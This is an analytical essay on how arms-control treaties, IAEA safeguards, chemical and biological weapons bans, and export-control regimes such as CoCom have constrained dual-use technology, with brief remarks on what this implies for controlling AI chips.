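# How far nuclear, chemical, biological and export controls have constrained dual-use technology, and what that implies for AI

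## What the regimes control and how they work

Dual-use technology means goods, materials or knowledge with both civilian and weapons uses. Since 1945 governments have tried to limit the weapons uses while leaving the civilian ones open, mainly through treaties and export controls. In a treaty, states promise not to build a kind of weapon and sometimes let inspectors verify the promise. Under export controls, the states that make sensitive goods refuse to sell them, or sell them only on conditions. A regime is a treaty or supplier agreement together with the bodies and national laws that carry it out.

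All of these regimes face the difficulty that civilian and military users often need the same items. The standard example is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. Power reactors mostly need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Most of the work also comes early. By the standard formula for separation work, with waste at 0.3 per cent, enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and make PVC pipe, but it is also an ingredient of the poison gas phosgene, and German troops released chlorine itself as a gas at Ypres in 1915. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow anthrax for a weapon. An AI chip that trains a model to search for drugs can also train one to plan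 cyberattacks. An inspector can measure how far a batch of uranium has been enriched, but cannot tell from examining a chip what it has been used for.

### The nuclear bargain

States began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It now has 191 members, according to Anadolu Agency. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

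The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had are the nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They undertake not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them (Article I). All other members undertake not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activity (Article III). In return, all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to share in the related trade (Article IV), and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline (Article VI).

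A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons may lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium if the material stays under inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called this right the regime's "Achilles' heel" because the technical step from civilian enrichment to weapons material is small, according to Anadolu Agency. Under Article X, a member may also leave the treaty by giving three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, and it keeps whatever skills it has acquired.

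### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) states that safeguards provide "credible assurances" but that absolute assurance is impossible.

Each NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on a model that the IAEA's board approved in 1971. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty but offer some civilian plants for inspection. States outside the NPT accept safeguards on particular items, usually because a foreign supplier insisted. However, a comprehensive agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, under an arrangement with the agency.

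The government then declares its stocks of nuclear material and the design of each plant, including the layout and the route the material takes through it. Before 1992, it did not have to submit the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, when the building might be nearly finished. The board changed the rule that year so that the government should report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

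Material accounting is the core of the system, and it works much like bookkeeping in a warehouse. The operator divides a site into areas and, for each one, keeps a balance over a set period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between recorded and measured nuclear material should be zero at a reactor, where fuel comes in countable assemblies. It almost never is at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and residue sticks in the pipes. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for several bombs, and even honest bookkeeping cannot remove it. Inspectors therefore work with probabilities. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives the detection probabilities then used in sampling plans as 90 per cent for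 a high level and 20 per cent for a low one, with the probability of a false alarm usually kept to 5 per cent or less.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. On a visit they compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and recordings. The glossary lists the tricks they should expect: dummy fuel assemblies, falsified records, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

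The agency uses the significant quantity to judge how much missing material should cause alarm. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors must notice a loss, starting from estimates of the time a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition states these goals as follows for states where the agency had not yet ruled out hidden activity.

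| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

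As the top row shows, a state that already held bomb-grade metal, and had everything else ready, could finish the parts weeks before a monthly check fell due. For this material, safeguards can deter and can raise an alarm, but they may not leave much time to act on it. The agency has since moved from uniform schedules towards a plan for each state. Its analysts map the plausible routes to one significant quantity and set the intensity of inspection accordingly. One such route would be to divert spent fuel, reprocess it covertly at a declared plant and make the metal at a hidden site.

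The older system's main weakness was that inspectors spent their time at declared plants, even though the comprehensive agreement had always covered all nuclear material in a state, declared or not. After discoveries of undeclared work in the early 1990s, the board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but states that accept it report on much more, including uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, counted 140 states with the protocol in force when he wrote about the regime's history in the magazine Asterisk. If a state lacks either the comprehensive agreement or the protocol, the agency does not conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use.

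Inspectors ask a state to explain anomalies, which may include a shortfall of a significant quantity of nuclear material, a broken seal or a refusal of access. The Director General reports unresolved cases to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board then takes a political vote on whether to find the state in non-compliance, and can refer it to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the agency itself cannot punish anyone. Decisions on sanctions and force fall to the Security Council, where the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto.

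### Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same rules to every member. No member may develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that had them must destroy them.

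The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons by their holder's intention, because much of the chemical industry handles poisons. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that are on none of the convention's lists. Chlorine is unlisted, for example, and a waterworks may hold it, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. The rule applies to newly invented nerve agents too.

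The convention's lists, called schedules, instead guide inspectors on where to look. Schedule 1 contains agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A member may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and declaration duties start at 100 grams a year for some laboratories. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which must be declared from 30 tonnes a year. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals can also face inspection, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Changing a schedule takes a formal procedure, and members added the Novichok family of nerve agents only in 2020, two years after someone had used one in Salisbury, although the criterion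 already made its use as a weapon illegal.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. New members must declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants within 30 days, and inspectors then monitor their destruction. Inspectors also make routine inspections of civilian plants, comparing each site with its declaration. The OPCW had completed 3,000 of these inspections at industrial sites by August 2015, when more than 80 states had plants liable to inspection, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). Outside laboratories analyse the samples and must keep passing proficiency tests to retain the work, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

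Any member that suspects another of a violation may request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or undeclared, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may still shroud equipment or restrict access to certain rooms to protect secrets unrelated to the complaint. On paper, this is a stronger power than most inspectorates have, but it depends on a government being willing to make the accusation in public.

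### Biological weapons: the same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force in 1975 and has more than 185 members. Its ban has the same shape as the chemical one: a member may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that no peaceful or protective purpose justifies. (The ban on using them in war goes back to the Geneva Protocol of 1925.)

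The BWC bans biological weapons but, unlike the CWC, has no inspectorate, no duty to declare plants and no schedule of agents. Members meet at review conferences, are supposed to exchange information each year, and may consult one another about suspicions or complain to the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues find no formal process for inspection or verification in the BWC, and they report that the United States rejected one proposed method out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

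Besides commercial secrecy, biological inspections face the problem that bacteria multiply. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium is scarce and does not multiply, but a state could destroy its stock of bacteria before a visit and regrow it from a vial afterwards. Inspectors therefore have no biological equivalent of the 8 kg threshold they use to judge how much missing plutonium matters. They would have to judge a laboratory by its equipment, staff, records and safety practices, and much of that would look alike in a defensive programme and an offensive one.

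### Export controls, from list to blacklist

Treaties bind states that might build weapons, and export controls extend to the firms that might supply them. Article III of the NPT also restricts exports, allowing members to sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. In 1971 a committee of supplier states under the Swiss official Claude Zangger began working out which goods this covered. In 1974 it produced the "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers safeguards.

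Most other export controls rest on national law and work in roughly the same way everywhere. Officials publish a list that describes goods by measurable properties, such as the volume of a fermenter, the strength of a steel or the processing performance of a chip. An exporter whose product matches an entry applies for a licence. The licensing office considers the destination, the buyer and the declared use, then refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as a promise not to resell. Many countries add a catch-all clause that, like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, covers unlisted items based on their intended use. Under this clause, an exporter needs a licence for any item they know is going to a weapons programme.

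End-use checks test whether a buyer is telling the truth about how goods will be used. Before a sale, an official may visit the address to see whether there is a plausible factory there, and afterwards someone may return to see whether the machine is still in it. These visits need the host government's consent, and a licensing state can make few of them compared with the number of shipments. Re-export rules are meant to keep controls in force after the first sale. The United States has the most extensive rules. It claims authority over American goods wherever they travel, over foreign products in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value (25 per cent for most destinations), and over some goods made abroad with American technology. Blacklists restrict sales to named customers. A supplier needs a licence to sell controlled goods, and sometimes any goods, to a company on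 the US Entity List, though a buyer can try to avoid this by registering a new company.

IAEA safeguards inspectors return to the same material year after year, whereas an export licensing officer makes one decision, at the point of sale, based largely on documents the buyer supplied.

Governments coordinate their lists through supplier groups, which are informal clubs without inspectors or courts of their own:

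- CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, worked from 1950 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China, and any Western member could veto another's request for an exception.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded as the London Club after India's nuclear test of 1974, covers reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, along with dual-use goods such as high-strength steel; 48 governments take part.
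- The Australia Group has since 1985 listed chemical precursors, pathogens and production equipment, including fermenters of 20 litres or more.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, begun in 1987 and now with 35 members, is strictest on missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996 and has 42 members, covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods, with lists that change only by consensus and no veto over another member's sales.

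### Five meanings of success

People who disagree about whether these controls have worked often mean different things by "worked." They may mean that fewer states try to get the weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but that number proves little without some estimate of how many would have wanted them if there had been no controls, because states that were never interested are not evidence that the controls worked.

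They may instead mean that the states which do try take longer. Delay is the most direct effect of export controls, and a delay of ten years can matter a great deal if a government falls or a rivalry eases in that time, even though the number of states that end up with weapons may be the same.

A regime can also succeed by detecting violators. To judge how well it does this, we need to know how many it missed, and those cases are discovered late, if at all.

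Getting a state to give up weapons it already has is a separate achievement, and so is preventing their use. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and then joined the NPT. This reversal was about as complete as possible, but it is unclear whether the treaty, sanctions or a changing government at home caused it. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the record on use need not match the record on membership or possession.

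These measures can move in opposite directions. When inspectors gain better instruments and wider access, they tend to find more violations, and the higher count can be mistaken for a rise in cheating.

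## Two explanations for why so few states have these weapons

Arguments about how well the nuclear regime has worked often begin with a warning from President John F. Kennedy. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, he said that there might be ten nuclear-armed states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). There were four at the time, the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France. By 1975 there were seven, counting China; Israel, which had secretly built a bomb in 1967; and India, which had tested a device in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine.

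Some scholars and officials credit treaties and inspectors for how few states have nuclear weapons. Others think most states never had a strong reason to build them, and that the superpowers pressured those that did to hold back. To weigh these explanations, it helps to know first how many new nuclear states anyone should have expected.

### How good was the forecast?

Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and he attached the words "unless we are successful" to his numbers. He partly succeeded when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a limited ban that August. His figures came from a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces from declassified files. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and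 Israel. China and Israel did so by that date, India and South Africa did later, and the other four never did. Pakistan and North Korea also acquired them, though neither was on his list.

McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. He judged Canada to be one to two years from a first test, but called its motivation "very low". He rated Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Brazil and Australia "low", and gave a plain "high" only to France and China. Many countries on the list could therefore build a bomb but had little wish to. By January 1966, more than two years before states began signing the NPT, American intelligence agencies expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years. The treaty should therefore not be credited with preventing 16 arsenals, the difference between the highest figure Kennedy mentioned, 25, and the nine states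 that have nuclear weapons.

The forecast that followed India's test is a better benchmark because it took motives into account. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear weapons, according to Robichaud's history in Asterisk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them since then, and South Africa dismantled its six. The gap between forecast and outcome is still sizeable and needs explaining.

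### The case for treaties and inspection

People who credit the treaties point first to the states that sought or explored a bomb and then dropped the effort. Well-known examples are Sweden, Australia, Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya. There is no agreed total, because some lists include governments that did little more than commission a study. Robichaud counts a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons left on their soil, in return for economic and security assistance. Iraq and Syria are separate cases because outsiders destroyed their facilities by force or under the terms that ended a war.

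Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries have the technical base for a bomb but have not built one. A lack of know-how cannot fully explain why these countries have no nuclear weapons.

The chemical record is more complete. The OPCW (2023) verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members of the convention had declared. Workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition on 7 July 2023. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, which together made up nearly all of the total. These figures cover only declared weapons, and Syria had hidden some of its stock. Still, the two largest owners destroyed their declared stocks under international inspection, which no nuclear-armed power has done with its arsenal.

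Nearly every state has also joined the three treaties. To see how a promise on paper might restrain a frightened government, suppose that the government wants a bomb mainly in case a rival gets one. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival is building a bomb, L the loss it would suffer if the rival had one and it did not, and C the cost of its own programme, including any punishment. It builds if

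q × L > C

With L at 100 and C at 20, the government builds once it thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. If inspections of the rival lower the government's estimate from 30 per cent to 10, it no longer has a reason to start. The rival can make the same calculation, so two countries that would have armed out of fear can both stay unarmed. Supporters call this reassurance. Regional agreements can add to it. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region. Robichaud argues that such zones let neighbours show one another credibly that they are not seeking the bomb.

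Early warning affects L. A government that expects a year's notice of a rival's bomb can hold off on building its own, because it would have time to seek allies, press for sanctions or start a programme. This only helps if the government trusts inspectors to notice the rival's work. In 1966 American intelligence agencies thought safeguards were likely to detect any significant diversion of material, but Lavoy finds that they lost confidence after India made its 1974 device with ostensibly peaceful facilities.

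Treaties may also strengthen opponents of the bomb at home. A weapons programme competes for money and scientists, so it usually has opponents inside the government. Once the country has ratified a treaty, a finance minister or diplomat who dislikes the programme can also object that it is illegal and would put foreign trade at risk. Research on war gives this some support. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites the political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 conflicts between 1900 and 1991, and notes that domestic institutions in democracies can make a government more likely to keep to a treaty even after its opponent has broken it. The effect may be weaker where it matters most, since Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea were all dictatorships when they pursued the bomb.

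Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered more than any material pressure. After China's first test in 1964, advisers to President Lyndon Johnson warned in the Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* of a growing belief that having a bomb marked a country as a world leader. Today a government that wants a bomb has to defy an agreement that nearly every other state has joined, and most governments see little military or political use in having one. The norm took hold only after the treaty was written in 1968. Robichaud calls the treaty in its early years "more signal than barrier", and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. Membership had reached 91 by 1975, and the supplier controls and a larger inspectorate came after India's test. Supporters of the treaties can therefore accept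 that the original agreement was weak, as long as the regime built around it later grew strong.

### The case for interest and power

The rival explanation is that governments mostly sign treaties giving up weapons they had already decided not to acquire. A 1985 memorandum by the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range American intelligence estimates, offers support for this. Its analysts concluded that proliferation had slowed mainly because leaders in the developing world had weaker incentives to seek the bomb than earlier analysts had assumed. They also called the nonproliferation regime a strong force, but credited much of its strength to the joint leadership of the two superpowers.

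Security guarantees weakened one of the main incentives to build nuclear weapons. A country under American nuclear protection has less to lose if a rival gets the bomb, so its L is smaller. Robichaud writes that after 1974 Washington reiterated its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons. The guarantees also gave Washington leverage, because allies that depended on its protection had to worry about losing it. American pressure of this kind helped end nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

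The Soviet Union was blunter with its own allies. McNamara's study estimated how many years most countries needed to reach a first test, but its entry for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland is "USSR prohibits". The Soviet Union also denied nuclear weapons to friendly states outside the alliance. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked both the Soviet Union and China for them in the 1960s, and both refused.

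Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argued in 2015 that the nuclear regime was a form of collusion between the superpowers. Each feared that the other's allies would get the bomb, and each had the most influence over its own allies. If both restrained their allies, both could be safer than if they competed to arm them. On this account, the NPT gave the two governments a common rule to impose, and inspectors helped each check that the other's allies were complying. This would also explain the treaty's unequal terms, since the states that wrote them already had the weapons.

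American documents from the 1960s contain much the same reasoning. Johnson's committee also considered whether to accept Indian or Japanese weapons as a counterweight to China's. According to its report, published by the Office of the Historian, members thought this might be tempting, but that a decision by either country to acquire them would probably lead to similar decisions in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt.

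In a 2015 article, the historian Francis Gavin describes "strategies of inhibition", a long American effort to keep both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons. A bomb lets a small country deter a far stronger one, so each new arsenal would have reduced American freedom of action. Gavin treats the NPT as one of many tools, along with alliances, arms sales, sanctions, sabotage and threats of preventive attack. Lavoy reports that the Kennedy administration considered striking China's nuclear plants together with the Soviets. Moscow rejected the idea, although both powers wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

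The chemical and biological bans also apply to the great powers, so power alone does not explain them. Sceptics argue that modern armies gave up weapons they did not much need. Gas drifts with the wind, and troops with masks and suits can fight through it. Germs take days to work and may infect the attacker's own side. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering or instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet nuclear states have kept them while agreeing to ban gas. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value, and conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are "not especially valuable".

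The standard example is President Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to renounce biological weapons, dispose of American stocks and limit research to defence, more than two years before the biological convention opened for signature. He did so without inspectors or a matching promise from Moscow. In public he stressed that such weapons could have uncontrollable consequences. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled a more practical argument, that the United States would never use germs and could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon promised not to use lethal gas first, but he kept chemical weapons for retaliation because his government valued them more than biological ones.

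The argument that these weapons had little military value is circular if the only evidence for it is that states agreed to ban them. Nixon's decision avoids this problem because it came before the ban. But not every government shared his view. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme after signing the convention, and the two superpowers are unlikely to have accumulated some 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents if their generals had thought them worthless. Low military value may help explain why a ban was possible, but it does not explain why the United States and Russia spent decades destroying those stocks under inspection.

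### Where the predictions differ

Treaties and power can both reduce L or raise C, so the same abstention often fits either explanation. Robichaud treats guarantees, controls and the threat of sanctions or force as reinforcing one another, which is probably right for much of the Cold War. But in some situations the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If treaties did most of the work | If interest and power did |
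|---|---|---|
| A state ends weapons work | It does so after joining and admitting inspectors | It decides first and joins afterwards |
| A member has a dangerous rival and no protector | It usually still abstains | It is a likely builder |
| An ally loses faith in its protector | It mostly keeps its promise | It starts to prepare |
| Nuclear-armed states fail to disarm | Other members' commitment weakens | Little changes |
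| A banned weapon would be useful in a war | Members mostly hold back | Members use it if they expect no serious answer |

The first prediction is the easiest to test with data, and researchers have tried to do so by comparing states before and after they joined the treaty. The second can be checked roughly against known cases. The three countries that built nuclear weapons after 1974 fit the explanation from power, because all felt seriously threatened and none had a security guarantee it fully trusted. Sweden and Egypt fit it less well, since both gave up without belonging to an alliance that would protect them with nuclear weapons. But they are weak evidence for the treaty too. Egypt abandoned its effort after losing the war of June 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature, and Sweden wound down its work while the treaty was still being negotiated.

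Lamberth and Scharre observe that pariah states have accounted for the occasional use of chemical weapons. Both explanations fit this pattern, because such governments have less reputation to lose. Gas keeps its military value against people who lack masks and cannot retaliate in kind, so cases where a member state uses it against them are more revealing. If the norm were strong enough to work without support from self-interest, it should hold in those cases too.

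### The bargain under strain in 2026

The later predictions in the table are becoming easier to test. Members of the NPT meet roughly every five years to review it and try to adopt a final document by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important reason was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." American diplomats insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under safeguards at the time. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

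Other disputes had caused the earlier failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that only Russia blocked agreement in 2022, whereas this time several countries were ready to do so and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided among themselves. Viet's account partly supports this second reading, since he said there was trouble with more than one section of the text.

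The arms control agreements between the largest nuclear powers have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Negotiators in New York dropped a direct call for talks on a successor, along with expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

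The number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but slowly. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm institute, estimates that there were 12,187 in January 2026, down from 12,241 a year earlier, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled retired weapons. The 2026 total is about a fifth of the 57,000 that the two superpowers had at the end of the Cold War. Over the same year, the number of warheads deployed on missiles and aircraft rose from 3,912 to 4,012, and North Korea's stock grew from 50 to 60, according to SIPRI figures reported in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. China's stock grew from 600 to as many as 620 and India's from 180 to about 190, according to The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron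 announced that France would add warheads and stop publishing how many it has, according to Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy*. SIPRI expects the long decline in the total to reverse in the coming years.

People who credit the treaty see these as serious losses. The states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in exchange for a promise of disarmament, but the nuclear powers are now adding to their arsenals. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime." The attacks on Iran also matter on this view, whatever Iran's own breaches, because a government may see less point in opening its plants to inspectors if other states bomb them anyway. Still, North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment describes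 the treaty as "not broken, but bent". He is somewhat reassured that its members still regard it as essential 16 years after they last agreed on a final document.

People who credit interest and power for the small number of nuclear-armed states worry less about the failure to adopt the document. The great powers built larger arsenals than today's in the treaty's early years, and the number of nuclear-armed states still grew slowly. To them, the attacks on Iran are a harsh form of the enforcement that has always backed the rules. They have more reason to worry about the quarrels among Washington, Moscow and Beijing. If few states have nuclear weapons because the great powers worked together to prevent their spread, the removal of North Korea from the draft may be a worse sign than the failure to adopt it.

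The chemical ban is under similar and growing pressure. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero told the convention's members that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since they signed it, and accused Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. Such use would be hard to explain both for those who attribute the ban's success to gas having little military value and for those who expect the norm alone to restrain a major power at war.

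## Whether export controls are worth their cost

Export controls cost companies sales, so the argument over them is largely about how much they cost. Defenders want to delay a determined state's access to a technology, and few claim that controls can prevent it forever. They think delay costs little when only a few countries make the goods and all of them refuse to sell. Critics reply that control lists go out of date and that allies sell what the strictest government refuses to, so the exporter loses a market with very little effect on the buyer.

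One rough calculation covers both positions. Let d be the number of years a control would delay the buyer if nobody else sold the goods, and v the value of each year's delay to the countries imposing it. Let s be the chance that the buyer finds another source, and K the cost to the exporting countries. The control pays if

(1 − s) × d × v > K

Suppose an export control costs $800 million and would delay a buyer by four years, with each year of delay worth $500 million. If the buyer has no other source, the delay is worth $2 billion, well above the cost. If another source would remove the delay entirely, the control costs more than its expected benefit once the chance of such a source passes 60 per cent. Most of the historical dispute is about the chance of another source and the cost of the control, partly because nobody has measured the value of a year's delay well.

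### How CoCom worked

The longest test of export controls was CoCom, a Cold War committee based in Paris, with no treaty behind it and no power to punish members. It kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, 1979). Members argued mainly about the industrial list. CoCom embargoed some goods on that list, set quotas for others, and for a third group required only that the seller monitor how the buyer used them.

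The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 in 1976. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government, which took the request to a weekly meeting where any member could block it. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and turned down 31. The United States objected to 30 of the 31.

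A refusal rate of 3 per cent does not prove the controls were lax, because it leaves out sales that companies never proposed and deals that governments preferred to settle privately, such as Britain's plan to sell Harrier jets to China. The Americans made about half the requests, because they had the computers that Eastern buyers most wanted. They also used their veto to bargain. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington let Britain export its slower computers to the East to keep Britain engaged with the committee, but kept faster machines under strict control.

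American aid had helped persuade the allies to join the controls. In 1949 aid to Western Europe was $6.3 billion, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid and the United States had lost that leverage, but the allies stayed in. West German and French officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment about American delays and about rivals who used the veto for commercial advantage, but none of them questioned the need to keep weapons technology from the Soviet Union.

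### Did it slow the Soviet Union down?

A US National Academies panel that studied the controls in 1987 judged that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up (in the chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*). An article in *Time* put the lag in computers at 3 to 10 years, depending on the type of computer. Estimates for machine tools are vaguer. The panel called the Soviets generally weak in automated manufacturing, and the CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* (1988) described a modernisation programme far behind schedule after nearly two and a half years.

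A country under export controls may lag in technology for other reasons. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on Soviet technology policy, argues that long-run progress depends on how well a country can absorb imported technology, spread it beyond a few showcase plants and improve on it. The Soviet economy was bad at all three. Even Pentagon officials who wanted tighter controls attributed Soviet dependence on imported technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy.

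Better evidence came from a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 he handed over documents on how Moscow collected Western technology. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a report from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, published much of their content. Each year Soviet weapons designers listed the equipment and documents they wanted, and a Military-Industrial Commission assigned the requests to spies, trade officials and visiting scientists, with about half a billion roubles to spend. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors met more than 3,500 requests in full. The Soviets estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved their engineers five years.

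Both sides in the dispute quote these files. Defenders point out that the collectors met only about a third of the requests in any one year. Western intelligence also thought that Moscow paid at least twice the market price for what it bought illegally. Critics note that about 70 per cent of the items obtained were under export control, and that this share was the same in the early 1980s as before Western governments tightened the rules. The figures may be unreliable because Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate their success. The 1987 panel also concluded that espionage was the most damaging channel, and export licensing can do little to stop it.

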